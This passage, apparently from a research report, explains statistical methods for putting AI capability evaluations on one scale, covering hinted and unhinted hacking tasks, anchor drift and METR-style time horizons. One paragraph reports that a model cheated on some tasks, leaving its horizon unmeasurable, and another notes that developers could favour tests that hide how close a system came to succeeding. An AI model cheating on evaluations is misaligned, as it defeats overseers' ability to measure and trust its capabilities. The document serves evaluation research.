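Each total is the number of anchors a system of that ability is expected to solve. Errors on different anchors can cancel in the total, so the method is less sensitive to them but also less likely to expose a bad anchor. Medical researchers use the method to put symptom questionnaires on one scale, as in *Establishing a common metric for patient-reported outcomes in cancer patients*.

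*Estimating Trends With Differential Item Functioning* cites simulations in which bell-shaped weights, which count the middle of the ability range most, gave the smallest errors. But evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually care most about the strongest system, which is at the edge of the range, where these weights let the curves disagree most.

Joint fitting, also called concurrent calibration, estimates every ability and difficulty together, so the results need no conversion. The analyst puts all the results in one table and leaves a cell blank where a system didn't attempt a task. *Towards standardized patient reported physical function outcome reporting* combined data sets for ten questionnaires in this way. The data sets have to overlap unless the analyst assumes that both groups have the same distribution of ability, which is usually reasonable only when people received their questions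 at random. An evaluator who fits two unconnected cyber tests together could make this assumption without noticing, because some software fits every group to one bell curve by default.

With fixed-parameter calibration, the analyst estimates the anchor tasks' parameters once and holds them constant while adding new tasks, so published difficulties don't change when the test grows. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) builds reusable anchor sets for language models in a similar way. It keeps a question as an anchor only if at least one model in a reference panel passes it between 20% and 80% of the time.

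### AI systems as the common test-takers

The systems have to be the anchors between hinted and unhinted tests, which makes this a single-group design. The tasks can't be the anchors, even though they are the same in both tests, because a hint changes a task's difficulty.

In human testing, *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* gave the same people a test on paper and on computer, and applied the mean-sigma formulas to their abilities instead of to task difficulties. It flagged anyone whose two results differed unusually widely and reported the link with and without them. Evaluators could do the same with AI systems whose hinted and unhinted results differ unusually widely.

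AI systems also avoid the main faults of the single-group design, because language models don't suffer from fatigue or practice effects, as Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. They had answers from thousands of models to five question-and-answer benchmarks. Fitting a whole benchmark at once would have taken too much computation, so they split each one into between 6 and 50 sets of questions, fitted the sets separately and linked them through the models, which had all answered every question.

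An agent can likewise attempt a task at every hint level in fresh runs, as long as the evaluator resets the target machines and deletes any notes the agent saved.

The RangeBench results from the previous section are enough for a small link of this kind. Mean-sigma linking of the four systems' success rates without hints and with the full set, in logits, gives

unaided = 0.98 × hinted − 1.87

By this formula, a system that broke through 50% of the ranges with full hints would break through about 13% without hints. The slope is close to 1 because all four systems gained almost the same amount from the hints.

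Four systems are too few to estimate the slope precisely, though. Leaving out each system in turn gives slopes from 0.88 to 1.12. For a new system that solves 40% of tasks with hints, the lines with the lowest and highest slopes both predict about 10% without hints. For one that solves 90% with hints, they predict 52% and 67%. The link is fairly reliable for systems like these four but much less so for stronger ones, which are the systems evaluators worry about.

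### How many systems a link needs

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines a link between two versions of the time horizon, a measure of AI autonomy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. METR replaced version 1.0 of its test with version 1.1, and seven models have results on both.

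Costa regressed the new horizons on the old ones, measuring both in doublings. The slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), and it stayed between 1.126 and 1.275 when he left out one model at a time. A model with twice another's horizon under version 1.0 had about 2.3 times its horizon under version 1.1. A forecaster who combined old results for older models with new results for newer ones would therefore mistake part of the effect of changing the test for progress.

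The regression treats the old horizons as exact, which Costa acknowledges is a simplification. Random error in them usually flattens the slope, so the true stretch may be larger. Mean-sigma linking would also give a steeper line here, because a regression slope equals the mean-sigma slope times the correlation between the two sets of results.

Seven models are enough to detect only large distortions. Costa calculates that a link of this kind has an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models with the same scatter and the same spread of ability.

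For hints, an evaluator may need fewer than 31 anchor systems. If the slope is wrong by 10%, a system 2 logits above the average anchor system is misplaced by 0.2 logits. That is small compared with how much systems differ in the help they get from a hint, but a 25% error would misplace the system by 0.5 logits, which is not small. Doubling the anchor systems' spread in ability cuts the number required to roughly a quarter, so eight or nine systems ranging from very weak to very strong could do about as well as 31 similar ones.

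Costa's other example shows why the unit matters. Six models had results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 in logits, 1.31 in raw percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of the scores, so the harder test looks like a constant shift only in logits. With six models, the interval for the logit slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16, which is too wide to establish that the shift is constant. Costa treats this pair only as a stress test, since MMLU-Pro changed the content of the questions as well as their difficulty.

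### Results that share a task

Hinted and unhinted results for one task share that task's quirks, so they break the assumption of local independence. The remedy is to add a task effect, u, to the hint-shift formula:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θₛ − bᵢ + hₖ + uₛᵢ

Here s is the system, i the task and k the hint level. The difficulty bᵢ includes anything about the task that affects all systems alike, such as a bug. The task effect uₛᵢ covers anything specific to one system on that task, such as knowing the software well. It averages zero over tasks and applies to all of the system's runs on the task, at every hint level.

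Leaving out u makes estimates look more precise than they are. Suppose u has a standard deviation of 1 logit, and a system attempts 40 tasks ten times each and succeeds on about half of the attempts. Treating the 400 runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.10 for the system's ability, but the correct figure is about 0.19. Running each task 100 times would reduce it only to 0.16, while running 160 tasks ten times each would reduce it to 0.09.

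Using the same tasks in the hinted and unhinted tests helps when the evaluator wants to estimate the hint's effect. The same u is in both results, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels it. In this example, the standard error of the hint's estimated effect would be about 0.14.

The cancellation is incomplete if the hint contains what the system already knew. A system familiar with a program gains little from being told where its flaw is, so familiarity raises its unhinted results more than its hinted ones. Giving u a separate but correlated value at each hint level allows for this.

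Analysts can check for leftover dependence with Q3, the correlation between the parts of two tasks' results that ability and difficulty don't explain. Li and colleagues found little leftover dependence in their five benchmarks. On two of them, about 1% of question pairs exceeded an adjusted Q3 of 0.20. Those pairs were separate questions, though, and two versions of the same hacking task would probably be well above 0.20 in a model without u.

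### A design for linking hint levels

An evaluator who wanted to put three hint levels on one scale could use a plan like this.

| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Systems | 12, from weak to the strongest available, six of them with downloadable weights |
| Tasks | 40, at least 20 of which some system solves unaided |
| Hint levels | None; the location of the flaw; its location and type |
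| Runs | 5 for each combination of system, task and level |
| Total | 7,200 runs |

The models with downloadable weights let evaluators test the same models again in later years, whereas a developer can withdraw or alter a model that it runs on its own servers. Costa recommends a fixed panel of downloadable models for tracking progress. The other six models should come from several developers, so that one company's training methods don't determine the link.

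Before the main runs, the evaluator should run a pilot and remove tasks that every system always solves at every hint level, or that no system ever solves at any level, because these add nothing to the link. The 20–80% rule from *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* would work for this. At least half of the remaining tasks need some unaided successes, since the unaided end of the scale depends on them. The evaluator should write all the hints before seeing any runs, and hints at a given level should give the same kind of information for every task.

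If systems succeed about 25% of the time unaided and 60% with a hint, 200 runs per system at each level would give each system's average shift a standard error of roughly 0.2 logits. For a single task, pooling all 12 systems would give a standard error of about 0.4 logits. Five runs per combination is few, but because of the task effect, extra money is better spent on more tasks than on more runs per combination. If each run may use 2.5 million tokens, as in the joint exercise by the UK, the EU and Australia, the whole design would use at most 18 billion tokens.

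A new system doesn't need to be tested on the full set. The evaluator can run 20 of the tasks five times unaided and five times with one level of hint, for a total of 200 runs, and then add tasks that suit the system's ability. The 20 tasks should be run in both versions, because linking two batches of tests through hinted tasks alone would assume that systems equally good at exploiting flaws are also equally good at searching for them. Exams that mix multiple-choice and written questions raise a similar problem, and *Exploring the Accuracy of MIRT Scale Linking Procedures for Mixed-format Tests* (2018) cites research suggesting that their anchors should contain both formats.

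Everything else, including the scaffold and the token budget, has to stay the same at all levels. In 1984 the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American students, changed how it measured reading in several ways. Its 1986 results showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. According to the National Research Council, later studies traced these losses to a number of very small effects that added up. A new scaffold, a longer time limit and a reworded instruction could have the same combined effect on an AI evaluation. The evaluator should also alternate hinted and unhinted runs, in case a developer updates a model partway through.

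### Anchors that change

An anchor task works only if groups of equal ability have the same chance of solving it. If their chances differ, the task has differential item functioning. With AI systems, a likely cause is that newer models' training data includes the task or its solution.

To measure how fast AI prices were falling at constant quality, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, put 782 models on one capability scale using their scores on 64 benchmarks. Ten of these benchmarks served as anchors between older and newer generations of tests. Zhu tested whether the anchors behaved the same way for models released in different years. Nine anchors had enough data for this test, and six of the nine behaved differently from year to year. Leaked test questions would produce this pattern, but Zhu notes that models from different years also differ in other ways.

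Removing the six anchors hardly changed the order of the models (the rankings with and without them had a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the distances between models enough to alter the price result. When Zhu used the capability estimates without allowing for error in them, the estimated yearly fall in price dropped from about 59% to 32%. With his pre-specified method, which allows for that error, it dropped from 40% to 29%, a change that could be due to chance.

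This result matters to evaluators who use hints because the effect of a hint is a distance on the scale. A link can rank every system correctly and still give the wrong distance, in logits, between hinted and unaided success.

Tests of anchors compare each anchor with the rest, so they would miss a change that made every anchor easier for newer models by the same amount. The analyst would see only an increase in ability. With six of nine anchors flagged, it isn't clear whether those six or the other three have drifted.

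Hints may also help detect leaked solutions. A model that has memorised the solution to a public hacking challenge will solve it unaided, so a hint will add almost nothing. If a hint on an old task helps less from one generation of models to the next, while hints on newly written tasks help as much as before, leaked solutions are a plausible explanation. If the models had instead become much better at searching, hints would help less on new tasks too.

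Li and colleagues measured how quickly an AI scale goes out of date. They estimated the difficulty of questions in ARC, a science test, from models released before May 2024 and used a short adaptive version of the test to measure later ones. At their strictest setting, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they chose the models at random. That loss is modest, but the questions were fixed and the models answered them in one go. A scale for agentic tasks with changing software could well go out of date faster.

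In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the states' own school tests, which carried consequences, than on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which carried none. The National Research Council explains that teaching moved closer to the content of the state tests, which made them easier for each new group of students, so a link to NAEP made at the start would become inaccurate. Links between a popular AI benchmark and other tests could become inaccurate in the same way if developers train their models on tasks resembling the benchmark.

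### Equating and weaker links

Test theorists generally set five requirements for equating two tests. The tests must measure the same thing and be equally reliable. The conversion of scores from test A to test B must be the exact reverse of the conversion from B to A. It must not matter to test-takers which test they take, and the conversion must be the same for every group of test-takers.

Hinted and unhinted tests can meet the requirement of reversibility, since mean-sigma linking gives the same line in both directions, but they are not equally reliable. Under the Rasch model, the information in one run is P(1 − P), where P is the success rate. This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% but about 0.05 at 5%. If hints raise a system's success rate from 5% to 50%, one hinted run can give about as much information as five unhinted ones.

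Hinted and unhinted tests also fail the requirement of indifference, which is that test takers should have no reason to prefer one test over the other. The National Research Council recounts testing lore that a weak student should choose the less reliable test for a better chance of a high score. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a developer who wants to show that a system is harmless wants a low score, and so would prefer the unhinted test, where the system can score zero without revealing how close it came to succeeding.

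Whether the hinted and unhinted tests measure the same thing depends on the hint. If the hint removes the search from a web task, for example, they measure different things.

The last requirement is one that evaluators can check with numbers. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, proposed two measures of how far a link varies between groups. One of them, for a given score x, is

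RMSD(x) = √(Σⱼ wⱼ (eⱼ(x) − e(x))²) / σ

Here e(x) is the converted score when all test-takers are analysed together, eⱼ(x) is the converted score for group j alone, wⱼ is that group's share of the test-takers, and σ is the standard deviation of scores on the test that x is converted to. The other measure averages this over all scores.

Suppose a hint is worth 1.2 logits to half of the systems and 1.8 to the other half, and unaided abilities have a standard deviation of 1. The common link uses 1.5, and the RMSD is 0.3. If a system solves half of a set of equally hard tasks with the hint, it would solve 18% unaided under the common link, but 23% or 14% under its own group's link. Vařejková and colleagues treat a difference as important if it exceeds half of a reported score point. By that rule, these differences of 4 to 5 percentage points are just small enough to ignore if an evaluator publishes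 success rates to the nearest 10 points, but too large if the rates are published to the nearest point.

The National Research Council describes three weaker kinds of link. Calibration connects tests that share a framework but differ in length, difficulty or reliability, such as tests for different school grades. Projection predicts the score on one test from the score on another without assuming they measure the same thing. Moderation matches two sets of scores by their distributions or by expert judgement and supports only very general comparisons.

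Projection always moves an outstanding system toward the average. Suppose hinted and unaided abilities have a correlation of 0.8. A system 2 standard deviations above average with hints has a predicted unaided ability 1.6 standard deviations above average, with a 95% range of about 0.4 to 2.8. A safety evaluator should therefore look at the top of the range as well as the central estimate. Predicting hinted ability from an unaided ability of 1.6 gives 1.28, not 2. As Holland notes, statisticians have known since the nineteenth century that the two predictions aren't each other's reverse.

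Congress asked the council whether existing American school tests could be put on one scale with each other and with NAEP. In 1999 the council concluded that this was not feasible for the full array of tests, and that using fewer tests wouldn't necessarily help unless they were very similar. It accepted that a link between two tests may be possible under limited conditions, depending on their content, format, margins of error, uses and consequences.

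Several of the studies behind this verdict found that links worked better for averages than for individuals. A link between North Carolina's tests and NAEP predicted statewide results with only modest error, but it needed separate adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups, so it was unsuitable for individual students. Dangerous capability evaluations nearly always assess an individual, the new system a developer wants to release.

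Even good links between tests can be short-lived. The Anchor Test Study connected eight reading tests in the 1970s. It cost $1 million and involved 200,000 students in one phase alone, but by the time the results came out, the tests had changed so much that the study was obsolete.

Hinted and unhinted versions of the same tasks are better suited to linking than the tests the council looked at, because they share targets and scoring rules, and the same systems can take both as often as the evaluator likes. They still cannot be truly equated, but calibration looks achievable when a hint makes the work easier without removing one kind of work entirely. RangeBench comes close to this, with a slope near 1, although four systems provide only limited evidence.

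If a hint removes the need for a distinct skill, as the list of vulnerable pages does in AgentCyberRange, evaluators should attempt no link stronger than projection. The correlation between hinted and unhinted ability helps show whether a hint does this. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends checking such correlations before applying one benchmark's results to another. It found a correlation of 0.99 between the easy and hard parts of ARC, but only 0.80 between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME mathematics contest, where its data were limited. For the language learners on Duolingo, the correlation between ability with and without hints was 0.69, which would call for projection.

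When a hinted score and an unhinted score come from different benchmarks with no systems or tasks in common, an evaluator can link them only at the level of moderation. The evaluator can then say that both systems look weak or that both look strong, but can't say how many logits apart they are.

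## Human working time as a measure of difficulty

When two benchmarks have no systems or tasks in common, an analyst can still put them on one scale by using an outside measure of difficulty, usually the time a skilled person needs for each task. METR introduced this method for software in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and others have since applied it to hacking.

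### From working time to a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They attempt each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, so times of one and four hours give two hours. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

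ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes, α is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time t doubles. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero. If β is 0.9 and the horizon is one hour, the agent's chances of success are as follows.

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
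| 30 minutes | 71% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 29% |
| 4 hours | 14% |

This agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times in five, is about 21 minutes.

If we write b for log₂(t) and θ for α/β, the right-hand side becomes β(θ − b), which is the item response formula. An ordinary IRT analysis estimates the difficulties from the AI results, but METR measures them beforehand by timing people. This removes the arbitrary zero point and unit. A one-minute task has a difficulty of 0, each doubling of human time adds 1, and a system with an ability of 6 has a horizon of 64 minutes. Two evaluators whose tests have nothing in common could therefore compare abilities directly, as long as a two-hour hacking task is about as hard for AI as a two-hour programming task.

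METR's original formula gives each AI system its own slope, whereas the 2PL model gives one to each task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 systems on 228 tasks. A version with one slope for all systems, which a METR researcher had already tried, predicted held-out results better than the original formula on 11 of 12 measures. That version is a Rasch model with task difficulties fixed in advance from human working times.

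The curve describes the average over tasks of a given length, and results on single tasks can be far from it. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 systems. If human time alone determined a system's chances, about 60% of its sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%.

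They also estimated a separate difficulty for each task from the AI results, and let the average difficulty follow a curve instead of a straight line as human time increases. Time predicted difficulty well over the whole range, but between 2 and 30 minutes the curve was nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

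When Nguyen and Fithian ignored human time and plotted the rescaled abilities from their model, the points almost coincided with the horizons from the straight-line model. METR's chart may therefore track growing ability well even where the minutes and hours on its axis are somewhat wrong. That would make it useful for comparing systems on METR's tasks, but it doesn't help an evaluator who needs accurate task times to connect two tests.

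### Horizons longer than the tasks

The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough that the model failed them. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that human times are more often guesses for long tasks than for short ones.

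In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on some tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The highest and lowest figures are more than four doublings apart, or about 4 logits at a slope of 0.9 logits per doubling. That is twice the effect of the full set of hints in RangeBench.

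*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One judgement task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The human times for the longest new tasks are estimates. Timing several professionals on a task that takes weeks would be very expensive, but relying on estimates makes the scale least certain for the strongest systems.

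### Horizons for hacking

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) was an early attempt to apply METR's method to cyberattack skills. Peters, a software engineer who paid for the work himself, called it a rough research note. He combined 552 tasks from five benchmarks. About two thirds were short exercises in writing commands, and the rest were CTF challenges, including the 40 in Cybench. Each model attempted each task once, with at most 25 tool calls on the harder challenges.

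The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every five months. The small model o4-mini came slightly ahead of o3, which Peters attributes to chance because he had only one attempt per task and few long tasks. He had no completion times from professionals, so he estimated the human time for most tasks with help from an AI model and used competition records for Cybench.

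Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, published a larger study in 2026. It used seven benchmarks, listed in 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*: Peters's five, plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which Peters had said he wanted to add. Ten security professionals calibrated the time estimates for 291 tasks. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours.

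The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a private set of cyber tasks covering skills such as reverse engineering and attacks on websites. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that experts were timed on more than a third of the tasks, and that the other times are expert estimates. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon, and in November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months.

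| Study | Source of human times | Success rate | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Competition records and AI-assisted estimates | 50% | 6 minutes (best models of mid-2025) | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 50% | About 3 hours (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex) | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI | Over a third timed, the rest estimated | 80% | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

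Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI can't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks are too easy to measure how far ahead the two models are. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep success rates low enough to measure.

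The two studies find similar doubling times but very different horizons. Peters's best model, with a six-minute horizon, came about ten months before Opus 4.6. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that horizon would have grown to about 20 minutes, but Lyptus reports three hours. The remaining factor of nine must come largely from differences between the studies, such as new estimates of human time and much looser limits on the agents.

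The success rate used to define a time horizon matters too. If β is 0.9, the 16-minute horizon AISI reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 80% success would be about 46 minutes at 50%.

Opus 4.6's results also allow a rough comparison between hacking and software tasks. Its horizon is about three hours for hacking in the Lyptus study and about 12 hours for software in METR's. These figures suggest that a hacking task is as hard for this model as a software task that takes people four times as long. The real gap could be much smaller, or reversed, because METR's interval for the model's horizon starts at 5.3 hours, and the two studies used different budgets and got their human times in different ways.

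### Predicting human time from AI results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, reversed METR's procedure by estimating task difficulties from AI results alone and then checking whether these matched human times. They fitted a 2PL model to the combined results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, then compared the difficulties with human times on the 170 tasks METR had at the time. The logarithm of human time rose roughly linearly with difficulty (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

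That is a strong relationship, but these tasks range from seconds to many hours, so predictions for single tasks can still be far off even when the overall fit is good. For example, if the times have a standard deviation of four doublings, an R² of 0.81 means that a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of about 3.3. A straight line can also fit well overall despite the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

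Liu, Gala and colleagues then used the line to predict human times on other benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that people had sorted into four ranges of working time, the median prediction rose from each range to the next. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded human time, and the R² was 0.45.

The Cybench result is weaker evidence than the 92.3% figure suggests. It rests on at most 39 tasks and leaves out every task that no model solved, because AI results can't show how hard such a task is. The errors were small but the R² was only 0.45, which also suggests that the remaining tasks did not differ much in length. If the R² refers to logarithms of time, as in the main fit, predicting the same average time for every task would have come within a factor of two on roughly four tasks out of five.

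Few of the models had attempted both METR's tasks and Cybench, so the link between the two relies heavily on models that share a third benchmark. Liu, Gala and colleagues also counted a model as successful on a METR task if it succeeded in at least half of its trials, which makes tasks look more sharply discriminating than they are. With eight trials, a model with a 73% chance of success on each would be counted as successful 96% of the time. Evaluators therefore could not use the estimated discrimination of METR's tasks, 3.92, to predict the outcome of single attempts.

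Their forecasts give a rough value for β, the slope relating success to task time. The best models in their data had a horizon of about two hours at 50% success and about 40 minutes at 80%. This threefold difference corresponds to a β of about 0.9 logits per doubling of task time.

### Whose time counts

METR's method treats each human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. If all the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

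An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor hardly affects the trend within one suite of tasks, but it matters a great deal in comparisons between two suites, because it may affect only one of them. ErnestScribbler also mentions a bias that the analysis could not test. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could change too.

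The clearest case of an error in only one suite comes from hacking competitions. *Cybench* measures difficulty by first solve time, the time until the first team submits the flag, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Hundreds or thousands of teams entered each competition, so the first to solve a challenge was exceptionally fast. If solving times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to that factor of 2.3, the fastest of 100 teams would need about an eighth of the typical time, and the fastest of 1,000 about a fifteenth. Team members may also share the work on a challenge, which shortens the recorded time. But the clock may run while a team is busy with other challenges, which makes the recorded time too long.

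Peters agreed with a reader that this could explain much of the gap between his six-minute horizon and the roughly one hour that METR had found for software at the time, since he had also used the Cybench records to estimate other times. The *BRIDGE* results are some evidence against this explanation. Liu, Gala and colleagues calibrated their scale on times from METR's paid professionals, so if Cybench's records were far below normal expert times, their predictions should have been far above the records, but the two were close. However, the models may also have found these challenges easy for their length, perhaps because people had published the solutions. That would have lowered the predictions, and could have brought them close to the records even if the records were far below normal expert times.

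METR's times, by contrast, are probably too long, because METR says its professionals know less about the code than someone who does the same job every day. An hour of a METR contractor's time therefore isn't equivalent to an hour on a competition scoreboard, and an evaluator can't combine the two measures without timing the same people on both kinds of task.

Even accurate human times can be a poor guide to difficulty for AI, because some tasks are quick for people and hard for AI, or the reverse. AISI acknowledges this about its own suite. Large differences between individual tasks matter little if they average out, but they can also vary systematically with the type of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, with less reliable data. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons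 differed greatly in length. For questions about videos, human time and AI success were only weakly correlated.

Human time is therefore a common unit for cyber and software tasks, but a minute may not mean the same difficulty in both. *BRIDGE* offers a way to check this. An evaluator could run the same AI systems on cyber and software tasks timed by the same professionals, estimate each task's difficulty from the AI results, and see whether one line relates difficulty to human time for both kinds of task. A single correction is enough if the cyber tasks sit a constant distance above the software line, but if the slopes differ, the correction depends on the length of the task.

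### What a hint does to human time

If human time measures difficulty, a hint that makes a task easier for AI should also make it quicker for people. METR's formula gives an exact prediction. A hint that shortens a task's human time from t to t′ should be worth

h = β log₂(t / t′)

logits to an AI system. With a β of 0.9, halving the human time should be worth 0.9 logits. The full hints in RangeBench, which were worth about 1.9 logits, should cut people's working time to about a quarter.

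If this held, evaluators could place a task on the scale even when no system solves it unaided. Suppose people need eight hours for a task alone and one hour with a hint, and a system succeeds in half of its hinted attempts. Eight hours is three doublings of one hour, or 2.7 logits, so the system's chance of succeeding unaided would be about 6%.

Some hints probably don't help people and AI models equally. In AgentCyberRange, a map of the network did not improve the agents' average performance, but it might well save a person hours of scanning. Naming a publicly known vulnerability could help a model that remembers a working attack more than it helps a person, who still has to look up the vulnerability and learn to exploit it. A page of notes also takes a person several minutes to read, which on a short task could cancel out the time the notes save.

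A hint that saves everyone the same share of the work may still help more on some tasks than on others. On Nguyen and Fithian's fitted curve, a hint that cuts a task from 30 minutes to 3 would make it hardly any easier for AI, while one that cuts a task from 5 hours to 30 minutes would make it much easier. The comparison should therefore use the fitted curve instead of a constant β.

The test is to time people on the same tasks with and without hints, run AI systems on both versions, and compare the time people save with the AI systems' gain in logits. Nobody can do a task both ways, because they would remember it from the first attempt. Each person should therefore get the hint on a random half of their tasks, so that differences in speed between people largely cancel.

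Suppose four people attempt each of 40 tasks with the hint and four others attempt it without, and times vary between people by the factor of 2.3 mentioned above. If the hint saves a similar share of the time on each task, the average saving over all tasks would have a standard error of about 0.13 doublings, or 0.12 logits. For a single task the standard error would be 0.85 doublings, which is too large to be very useful, so the analyst should compare kinds of hint instead of single tasks. The study would take 320 attempts, or 960 hours of skilled work if an attempt averages three hours.

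Leaving out the attempts that people abandon can hide the effect of a hint. Suppose half of the people finish a task in two hours without the hint and the rest give up after eight. With the hint, the first half finish in one hour and the others in four. The geometric mean of the successful times is two hours in both cases, so the hint appears to save no time, although it at least halved everyone's time. Analysts should record an abandoned attempt as "more than eight hours" and use survival analysis, which medical researchers use to account for patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

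*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), a related experiment by the policy research organisation RAND for the UK AI Security Institute, gave people AI help instead of written hints. It aimed to measure how access to AI affects the offensive cyber work of people below expert level. AI help adapts to whatever the person asks, so its effect can't be used to estimate the value of a fixed hint.

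RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that the harder CTF challenges were very difficult for both novices and technically trained participants, even with eight hours and the chatbots available in August 2025. A hint study that recruited such people would record mostly abandoned attempts, at least on the tasks without hints, and so would yield very few usable times.

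METR and the UK AI Security Institute could run a cheaper version, since both already have professionals' times for many tasks without hints. They would need new people only for the hinted versions, plus a few repeats without hints to check that the new group is as fast as the old one. They would also have to match each time to the right hint level. For example, CyberGym's main setting includes a description of the flaw, so a time estimate for an expert who starts with only the source code would overstate the difficulty of the agent's task.

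## Unsolved tasks and small samples of models

When no AI system solves a task, the failures show that the task is hard but not how hard. Timing people on the task with and without a hint could place it on the difficulty scale.

### What a run of failures shows

Under the Rasch model, a system with ability θ fails a task of difficulty b on n attempts in a row with probability σ(b − θ)ⁿ. This probability keeps growing as b grows, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. The failures still rule out low difficulties, and the table gives the lower limits at 95% confidence.

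| Failed attempts, no successes | Success rate is at most | Difficulty exceeds ability by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1.1 logits |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.5 logits |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5.8 logits |

Ten times as many failures raise the lower limit by only about 2.4 logits. (A task that every system always solves has only an upper limit, which is the trouble with benchmarks near their ceiling.)

Software usually reports a difficulty for unsolved tasks anyway. The Rasch program Winsteps sets them aside, estimates everything else, and then imputes their difficulty (Linacre, *Extreme scores*). *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* (Wright, 1998) lists eight ways to choose that value. One of the simplest is to count half a success across all the attempts. For ten failures, this gives a success rate of 5%, which puts the task 2.9 logits above the system's ability. Wright's rule of thumb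 is to place the task 1.0 to 1.2 logits above the difficulty that a single success would have given, and he asks for "convincing justification" for going further.

All eight methods rely on the assumption that no question is far beyond the test-takers' reach. This is reasonable for a school exam but much less so for a dangerous capability evaluation, where evaluators may include a task because they expect current systems to fail it.

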